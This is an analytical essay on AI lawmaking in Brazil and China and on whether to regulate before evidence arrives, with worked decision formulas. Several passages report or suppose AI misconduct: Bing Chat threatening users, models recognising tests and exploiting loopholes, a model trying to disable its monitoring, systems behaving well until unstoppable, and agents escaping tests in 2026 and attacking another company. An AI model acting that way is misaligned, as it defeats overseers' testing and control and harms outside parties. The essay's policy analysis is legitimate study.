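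The jurists borrowed their most technical wording. They defined an AI system as a computer system with different degrees of autonomy, designed to "infer" how to achieve a set of objectives, according to the magazine MundoCoop. This definition closely follows the text that EU governments were negotiating at the time and happened to adopt on the day the jurists delivered theirs. The Brazilian draft therefore inherited the EU's difficulty with the word "infer", whose meaning the EU had not yet settled. The jurists' report also drew on the OECD's recommendations, as Bill 21/2020 had, according to Palhares and Villela (2023) in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*.

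### Where three provisions came from

The draft draws most on legal scholarship in its rights for affected people. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. They could also contest any decision by the system that had legal or other significant effects, and ask for a human to intervene. The jurists called their aim "informational due process", meaning that when a computer helps to decide, people should be able to learn the case against them and answer it, as they can in court. The American law professor Danielle Citron had developed a similar idea in 2008, and Bioni had written about the Brazilian version in 2020.

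The draft also reopened an earlier political dispute. Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people ask for a review of automated decisions, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause requiring a person to carry out the review. Some scholars who had worked on data protection could now propose human intervention again in a different law.

The commission adapted its risk tiers from the EU's approach. Its draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposed strict duties on others. The jurists insisted that the draft was not a "legal transplant", which is fair, since some parts are clearly Brazilian. They took definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had given constitutional rank, and made harm to vulnerable groups a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. They also wanted a public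 database of impact assessments for AI systems. An opinion article on the news site RedeGN described the draft as strongly inspired by the EU's proposal, which is also fair, given the origin of the risk tiers.

The commission reversed Bill 21/2020's approach to liability. A company that supplied or operated a high-risk system, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, would have to pay for harm the system caused even if the company had taken every precaution. For other systems, such as a film-recommendation service, the law would presume that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

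The European Parliament had recommended a very similar division in October 2020, though the EU never enacted it. Brazil also had a precedent in its own consumer code, which has made suppliers liable without fault since 1990. The commission included Claudia Lima Marques, a leading scholar of that code.

Unlike the EU, the jurists named precaution in their text. Article 3 of their draft required AI systems to observe the principle of "prevention, precaution and mitigation of systemic risks", including risks from unintended uses and unforeseen effects. But the draft did not say what a developer must do when the evidence is uncertain, so the principle would probably have mattered mainly to judges and regulators interpreting other articles. The draft's stricter duties applied to listed uses of AI, and it had no chapter on the most capable models. The jurists approved the text on 1 December 2022,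 the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### From the jurists' draft to the Senate's vote

Pacheco introduced the commission's text, with few changes, as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, confirmed in his report that it was largely based on the jurists' draft. A temporary Senate committee began examining the bill in August 2023, together with every other AI bill in the Senate.

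Engineers and companies had more opportunity to change the text at this stage. Senator Marcos Pontes, an aerospace engineer and former astronaut, proposed a replacement for the whole bill. Industry groups argued that the rules would burden Brazilian companies, and the committee postponed its vote several times. The news site Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that senators proposed nearly 200 amendments.

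The Senate kept the risk tiers and the main rights of affected people, but it limited the right to contest a decision to high-risk systems and made human review depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It dropped the jurists' special rules on liability and referred courts to the existing civil and consumer codes. Consumers could still rely on liability without fault, but other victims lost the automatic protection the jurists had planned. However, a judge could shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim was at a disadvantage.

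The Senate also added rules on general-purpose and generative AI, because ChatGPT had made them hard to leave out. On copyright, the jurists had mainly wanted to let researchers, journalists, libraries and museums analyse protected works. The Senate added a duty for AI developers to pay rights holders. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) says this duty remains in the bill.

A last-minute deal between the government and the opposition removed more text, for reasons that had little to do with technical advice. The opposition feared that passages requiring AI systems to respect the "integrity of information" and help combat disinformation would lead to censorship. Gomes cut some passages, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, according to a report by Brasil de Fato. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which did not record how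 each senator voted.

### Waiting in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The news site Congresso em Foco reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and that Luísa Canziani became chair of a special committee. Canziani had helped to produce the text that the jurists wanted to replace, by rewriting Bill 21/2020 before the Chamber passed it.

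The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to a review by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The Chamber had still not voted by 9 June 2026, when Motta said that Ribeiro's report was unfinished and that he needed to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An agreement matters because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

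By 1 October, deputies were discussing the bill together with 37 related proposals, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias. The government had also sent a companion bill to set up the national system of AI regulators. Business criticism had continued in May, when a commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable could have the opposite effect. Bill 2338/2023 was still in the Chamber in early November, almost four years after the jurists finished their draft.

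### Two unofficial drafts in China

In June 2023, China's cabinet, the State Council, announced plans to submit a draft AI law to the national legislature. Two groups of scholars then published complete drafts. In August, a team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released a "model law", which it later revised. In March 2024, a group of law professors led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published its own proposal. Zhang was a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

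| | Academy's model law, first version (2023) | Law professors' proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development, supply and use of AI | Development, supply and use of AI, with special rules for fields such as medicine and the courts |
| Government permission | A licence for anything on a "negative list"; registration for the rest | No negative list; extra duties for "critical AI" |
| Advanced AI | Developers of foundation models must set up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a yearly report | A model can count as critical because of its computing power, number of parameters or number of users; providers of general AI must align it with human values |
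| Help for developers | Public support for research and computing infrastructure | Also allows them to use copyrighted data for training under certain conditions |

The negative list in the Chinese scholars' model law was the boldest idea in either draft. China already uses such lists for industries that investors may enter only with permission. Under the model law, a new national AI office would list the AI products and services that could do the most harm, and companies would need a licence even to develop them. This is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, though the rules for anything not on the list would be fairly light. The law's effect would depend almost entirely on what officials put on the list, which the scholars left open.

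The law professors relied more on supervising AI than on requiring permission for it. Their category of critical AI covered very large models, systems in essential infrastructure, and systems that seriously affect people's lives or freedom. It therefore combined the EU's concern with how people use AI and the American concern with the most capable models. Neither draft included a numerical threshold like the EU's for compute.

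Both groups dealt with advanced models more directly than the Brazilian jurists had. One reason may be that the Chinese scholars wrote after ChatGPT's release.

### Why China kept to narrow rules

The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plan again in 2024, but not in 2025. Its 2025 plan included only a commitment to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and the national legislature's 2025 plan used similar language. Neither group's draft had become a bill.

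China already had another way of regulating AI. Since 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other agencies have issued binding rules for one technology at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms and then synthetic media. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Agencies can make and revise such rules much faster than the legislature can pass a statute. They can also respond to a specific problem, such as unlabelled AI images, without first settling which of them should be in charge of AI as a whole.

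Economic competition probably mattered as well, since a general law with licences might have slowed Chinese companies while they were trying to catch up with American ones. The regulator showed the same caution with the generative AI rules. Its draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. After consultation, it asked them instead to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public in China. However, narrow rules can leave a danger unregulated if it does not belong to any particular product, such as an AI agent escaping during a company's internal tests.

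In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the country's Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening the monitoring of risks. It sets out policy for the government but gives developers few specific duties.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). Such standards could cover development and testing, which the generative AI rules mostly leave out. The announcement makes new duties more likely but does not create any yet. The agency cannot pass a statute itself, and "legislation" could mean further narrow rules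 as easily as a general law.

It came five weeks after a meeting at which, according to Senado Notícias, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump ruled out AI regulation. China may therefore tighten its domestic rules without an agreement with the United States.

### "Under human control" in Chinese documents

Chinese officials have written about keeping AI under control for years, though not always in the same sense. In its 2017 plan for AI, the State Council called for the technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable", which could refer to ordinary security as much as to machines that resist people. In September 2021, a government committee of experts chaired by the public policy scholar Xue Lan issued more precise ethical norms, under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. The government repeated the demand for human control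 in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control.

In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards explicitly warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. In a second version a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's basic principles.

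In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

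None of these documents imposes a legal duty on developers. The ethical norms and the safety framework are guidance, the declaration is a political commitment, and an essay in a party journal can influence officials but does not change the law. Neither the generative AI rules nor the new article in the Cybersecurity Law mentions loss of control. The closest binding rule may be a 2023 regulation on research ethics, which requires outside experts to review the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. This could cover some dangerous research, but it does not require anyone to test whether a model would evade its operators.

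### How far the scholars determined the text

Brazil's jurists had much more influence than either Chinese group, mainly because the president of the Senate had asked for their draft and then introduced it under his own name. Critics therefore had to amend the jurists' text instead of starting from another one. The risk tiers and most of the rights survived almost 200 amendments, but the liability rules did not, even though liability was the subject the jurists knew best. Senators had to decide who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and companies had a large financial interest in that decision.

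No one was obliged to respond to the Chinese scholars' drafts, whatever their quality. Some of the scholars' ideas resemble official policy, but those ideas also resemble foreign laws and earlier Chinese regulations, so the resemblance to policy is weak evidence that the scholars influenced it. Committees of policy and technical experts introduced the official language on loss of control, and the law professors had little visible part in it. If the planning agency's announcement leads to a general law, the government's drafters could still adopt the negative list or the category of critical AI.

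## Acting early or waiting for evidence: the arguments tested

Brazil's jurists wrote precaution into their draft without stating what anyone must do when the evidence is uncertain. AI researchers have argued about what to do in that situation since 2024, when SB 1047 divided them. Some want legislators to meet a high standard of proof before they adopt strict rules. Others reply that companies hold most of the evidence, so a legislature that waits for proof may never receive it. The two camps agree on more than they appear to, and a simple calculation helps identify which of their remaining disagreements would change a legislator's decision.

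### The case for a high standard of proof

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the danger could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", but the term presumably applies more to bans and licensing than to reporting duties.

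They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. If a library book explains how to make a poison as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. They also complained that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order.

The academics wanted governments to prepare in the meantime. They called for early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with reports of real harm, and for a "blueprint" that would match possible future conditions to policy responses. People who disagree about the odds of a disaster might still agree in advance, for example, that a model should need a licence if it helps novices make a biological weapon.

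Other sceptics stress the drawbacks of precaution. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares strict precaution to forbidding ships to leave port, and argues that most of the losses it causes are invisible because they are inventions that nobody makes. AEI, a free-market American think tank, warns that precaution can distort regulators' priorities and serve as an excuse for protectionism. It prefers rules for particular applications of AI. These losses may be large, but a forgone invention is as hard to demonstrate as a disaster that has not happened, so a consistent standard of proof would apply to both.

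### The trouble with extinction forecasts

Supporters of strict rules often cite estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to disregard these estimates. Narayanan also co-wrote the academics' statement.

A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with theory. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one strike, because physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit, and thousands of small impacts supply the data. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters rely on their own judgment, and their estimates differ enormously.

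In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Few participants changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

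A good record of forecasting elections or wars also cannot show whom to trust about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. Detecting the difference from their scores would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore greatly overstate the probability of rare disasters without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

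This is a convincing argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it does not show that the true chance is small. One reader replied to the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their case against restrictions depends more on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would accept policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

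### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

Long before the dispute about AI, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose a regulator refuses to license an AI model until its developer proves it safe. The refusal may prevent an accident, but it may also delay a tool that would have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did. A rule against anything not proven harmless would therefore forbid both licensing the model and refusing to license it.

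A government can escape this paralysis by deciding which danger matters most, but the principle does not help it choose. The weak version avoids the problem because it only removes one excuse for delay. Governments also use precaution without becoming paralysed. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, an earlier version of the same argument, Congress and the federal courts have built precaution into some American law without using the term.

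As an alternative, Sunstein's *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) recommended balancing costs against benefits. That is difficult to combine with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because weighing the cost of a rule against a possible disaster requires some idea of how likely the disaster is.

### How developers shape the evidence

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists disagree about AI's threat to human existence, the precautionary principle could in theory require governments to regulate AI. Opponents of regulation cite the same disagreement as a reason to hold back.

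*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies decide what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down at all. One legal guide warns American firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opponent in court.

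Researchers' choices leave further gaps in the evidence. They can easily test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but they find it harder to measure subtler associations that affect how it describes people. Many researchers also depend on the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each ranked among the top twenty contributors of papers to a leading AI conference in 2023.

A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after nine successful flights, which had made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings. Casper and colleagues fear that a legislature looking only at past harm would make the same mistake with AI.

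Their historical argument draws on disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, companies promoted biased science and insisted that there was not yet enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

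Green knew the tactic from the inside, but his experience does not show that everyone who asks for proof is using it. Casper and colleagues also chose disputes in which the early warnings turned out to be right. The California report's history has the same weakness. Their point about disclosure is fairer. Five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement had ties to AI companies that it did not mention, and one was Meta's vice president of AI research. The academics later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they do not refute its argument.

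### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules would produce the missing information.

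The researchers list fifteen goals for such rules. Governments could require developers to register advanced models, have outsiders assess them, report incidents and document whether they can shut a model down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted fourteen of the fifteen at least in part, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since adopted several through SB 53, but not independent assessments.

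One goal is to let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with its competitors'. A company that skipped a test its rivals had run would look careless, so every company would have a reason to test. This could work well, but it also weakens the claim that process rules impose only a light burden, because a rule that exposes companies to damages soon changes what they do. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without estimating it. That description is plausible for a form but less so for a yearly outside assessment.

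The camps have since moved closer together. The 2024 statement had already supported transparency, incident reports and perhaps a registry, though mostly as subjects for study. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about a later paper in *Science*, Bommasani acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance" and said that policy should speed up the production of evidence. All three leaders of California's working group, whose report had made the same argument, co-wrote the *Science* paper.

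Both camps now support more disclosure of how companies reduce risks, testing by outsiders, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would allow these measures, since disclosure is useful even if AI never poses an existential threat. The camps still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop or delay a model before anyone has proved it dangerous.

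### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio led with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend either course.

Researchers have good evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from AI's use in cyberattacks. The dilemma is harder for dangers that depend on future abilities, because the evidence for them is less direct. Bengio's team judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

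Science may also be too slow. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. That October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were already publishing an update. The 2026 edition covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out the agents that escaped from tests in summer 2026.

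### A formula for the choice

Suppose a legislature is considering a strict rule, such as licences for advanced models. Five quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the danger is real
- L, the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts
- e, the share of that loss the rule would prevent
- C, the cost of the rule
- q, the chance that, if the danger is real, proof arrives in time to act

If the legislature acts now, it pays C for certain. The rule does not prevent everything, so the average total cost is

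C + p(1 − e)L.

If the legislature waits and the danger is not real, it loses nothing. If the danger is real, there is a chance q that proof arrives in time. The legislature then adopts the same rule and suffers C + (1 − e)L. Otherwise it suffers the whole loss, L. The average cost of waiting is

p[q(C + (1 − e)L) + (1 − q)L].

Acting now is better if its average cost is lower. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both expressions leaves C < p[qC + (1 − q)eL], so the legislature should act now if

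p > C / [qC + (1 − q)eL].

Suppose, with invented figures, that the strict rule has C = 5 and L = 1,000, in the same unit, and e = 0.3. If proof never arrives in time (q = 0), the cut-off is 5 / 300, or about 1.7%. If it arrives in time in four cases out of five (q = 0.8), the cut-off rises to 5 / (4 + 60), or about 7.8%. A better chance of timely proof therefore strengthens the case for waiting.

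A disclosure rule is cheaper than licensing but prevents less harm. With C = 0.1 and e = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.1% if proof never arrives in time and about 0.5% if q is 0.8. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely can therefore reject licensing and still support disclosure.

Disclosure may also help proof arrive sooner, which these cut-offs don't take into account. Suppose p is 1%, so the legislature is right to wait before adopting the strict rule. If disclosure raises q from 0.2 to 0.5, it saves p × 0.3 × (eL − C) = 0.01 × 0.3 × 295, or about 0.9, which is nine times the cost of the disclosure rule. Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules is therefore strongest as a supplement to waiting, and it does not depend on a high estimate of the danger.

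The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the strict rule would prevent. If it would prevent only 3% instead of 30%, the cut-off at q = 0 rises from 1.7% to 17%. Evidence that a particular rule would reduce the danger therefore matters just as much as the size of the danger, which is what campaigners usually argue about. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, e is negative and no estimate of the danger could justify the restrictions.

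### How far apart the forecasts are

The table applies the invented cut-offs to real forecasts of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. Two come from the 2022 tournament, and the other two from a study in which a "concerned" group gave an estimate 250 times as high as that of a group of sceptics. Lohn (2026) cites the study in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to illustrate the disagreement.

| Forecast | Strict rule, no timely proof (cut-off 1.7%) | Strict rule, proof likely (7.8%) | Disclosure, no timely proof (0.1%) | Disclosure, proof likely (0.5%) |
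|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group: 0.1% | Wait | Wait | Break-even | Wait |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% | Wait | Wait | Act | Wait |
| Median AI expert: 3% | Act | Wait | Act | Act |
| Concerned group: 25% | Act | Act | Act | Act |

The forecasts differ widely enough to reverse the decision on the strict rule. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the experts who contributed to the 2026 safety report also disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. The tournament forecasts date from 2022, so they don't account for the agents that escaped in 2026.

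Lohn, an analyst at a Georgetown University research centre, thinks that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single number. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that at least one side has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

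An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25% might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against. Another expert could give the same answer with 0.1% of evidence for, 0.3% against and almost complete ignorance about the rest. The first expert makes a much stronger claim, and a legislator should treat the two differently. Lohn suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a disaster and the evidence against it separately.

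These questions would show whether two experts disagree about evidence or are both mostly guessing, but they would not settle whether to act. For the second expert, the formula would have to use a range from 0.1% to 99.7%, which gives no clear answer on the strict rule.

### Rules that outlast the danger

The formula assigns a fixed cost of 5 to an unnecessary rule, but the actual cost depends on whether the legislature can undo it. Suppose proof is likely to arrive in time (q = 0.8), and an effective rule still costs 5 if the danger is real. If the legislature soon repeals an unnecessary rule, so that it costs only 2.5, the cut-off falls from 7.8% to 4.1%. If an unnecessary rule becomes permanent and costs 20, the cut-off rises to 25%.

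Recent evidence on whether AI rules are easy to reverse is mixed. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect, which suggests that governments can back down quickly when companies complain. Yet the Commission has not revised its ageing compute threshold. A fixed expiry date would make a rule easier to undo, but it would also make it easier for an industry to wait until the rule lapsed.

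Permitting a technology can be irreversible too. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies. Economists have recognised since the 1970s that when people expect to learn more, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep their options open. That favours both temporary limits on irreversible steps and rules that legislators can easily repeal.

### Unlimited losses and unequal costs

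Extinction causes a different problem, because some people consider the loss practically infinite. As L grows, the cut-off falls towards zero, and even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify almost any rule that reduces the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly cost. The same reasoning could justify the opposite policy, since someone could claim a tiny chance that advanced AI will save humanity from a pandemic. A legislature can avoid this problem only by setting a limit on L or refusing to act on extremely small probabilities, and both choices are value judgments.

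The formula also adds everyone's losses together regardless of who bears them. A ban on openly released models would fall mostly on the researchers and small companies that use them, while a disaster could kill people in countries that had no say in the decision. Two legislatures could agree on every number and still reach different decisions because they disagree about whom it is fair to burden.

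### Precaution and innovation in one calculation

European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, under which the EU should assess and address every proposed law's effect on innovation. In its strongest form, the principle would permit any new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. This is the opposite of strong precaution, and no government could follow both. The weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because under each, a government would consider a downside it might otherwise ignore.

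Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, puts both costs into one calculation. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model tried to disable its monitoring. Legislators should ask how many times more likely this result would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio. If no further evidence is coming, legislators should act when the ratio exceeds

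[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative],

where p is the chance they gave the danger before seeing the result.

With the strict rule, a false positive costs 5 and a false negative costs 295, which is the 300 the rule would have saved minus its own cost. A legislator who starts with a 1% probability that the danger is real should act only if the result is at least about 1.7 times as likely in a world with the danger as in one without it (99 × 5 / 295). If the starting probability is 0.1%, the result must be about 17 times as likely. If it is 5%, the legislator should act unless the result is at least three times as likely in a world without the danger.

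Weak precaution and the weak innovation principle are two ends of the same scale. Legislators should act on slight evidence if missing a danger would do far more harm than a needless rule, let the technology proceed if the needless rule would do far more harm, and keep monitoring in the cases between. The strong forms of both principles do not fit on this scale because they treat one kind of error as infinitely harmful, so no evidence could change the decision.

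The calculation also helps explain why the dispute about AI is so hard to resolve. If studies can barely distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, people's decisions depend almost entirely on their starting assumptions and values.

To use this method for a particular rule, someone must estimate how much harm each error would cause. That is feasible for an AI medical device in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that limits how many people a new product can affect. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything people might do with it.

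### Would a warning come first?

The value of q may matter more than any forecast of extinction, and experts disagree about it too. People who expect AI to improve gradually also expect smaller accidents before a large one, which would give legislators time to react. Others fear that a capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, or that AI systems that improve other AI systems could make progress too fast for any legislature to respond. Bengio's finding that models increasingly recognise tests supports a lower estimate of q, because tests may give no warning about a model that behaves differently when tested.

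Legislators also have to act on a warning in time. Suppose the chance of a clear warning is 90%, but the chance that a legislature responds to it quickly enough is 30%. Then q is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the cut-off for the strict rule is about 2.3%, close to the figure for no warning. The slow response to the evidence on tobacco is a reason to use a low number for the chance of a quick response.

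### Do the 2026 incidents count as evidence?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from its tests and attacked another company. No such incident was known when Newsom and the academics asked for evidence in 2024. The incident is better evidence than an open letter or a contrived experiment, because it involved real computer systems and an outside evaluator investigated it. It also resembles the early warnings that Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to look for.

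Sceptics can reply that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. The 2026 safety report uses "loss of control" only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI was not in that position. The incident could therefore be evidence of careless security more than of a threat to humanity.

Likelihood ratios make this disagreement more precise. If such an incident is three times as likely in a world where AI threatens human survival, someone who started with a 1% estimate of that threat should now be at about 2.9%, above the lower cut-off for the strict rule. If it is ten times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 9.2%, above both cut-offs. Even with the tenfold ratio, someone who started at 0.1% would reach only about 1%, enough for disclosure but not for the strict rule. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the incidents should most affect people whose starting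 estimates were in the middle.

The same events can also strengthen the case for waiting. If agents escape and cause limited damage before any system can cause a catastrophe, then warnings sometimes come first, which raises q. Whether that is reassuring depends on how governments respond to the warnings, and Congress had not passed any of the new bills by early December.

The blueprint that the academics proposed in 2024 could have reduced this argument. If legislators had agreed beforehand how to respond to an escape of a certain severity, they could have compared July's events with the agreed description. Sceptics would have found it harder to ask for stronger proof afterwards, and campaigners could not have treated every failure as confirmation of the worst case.
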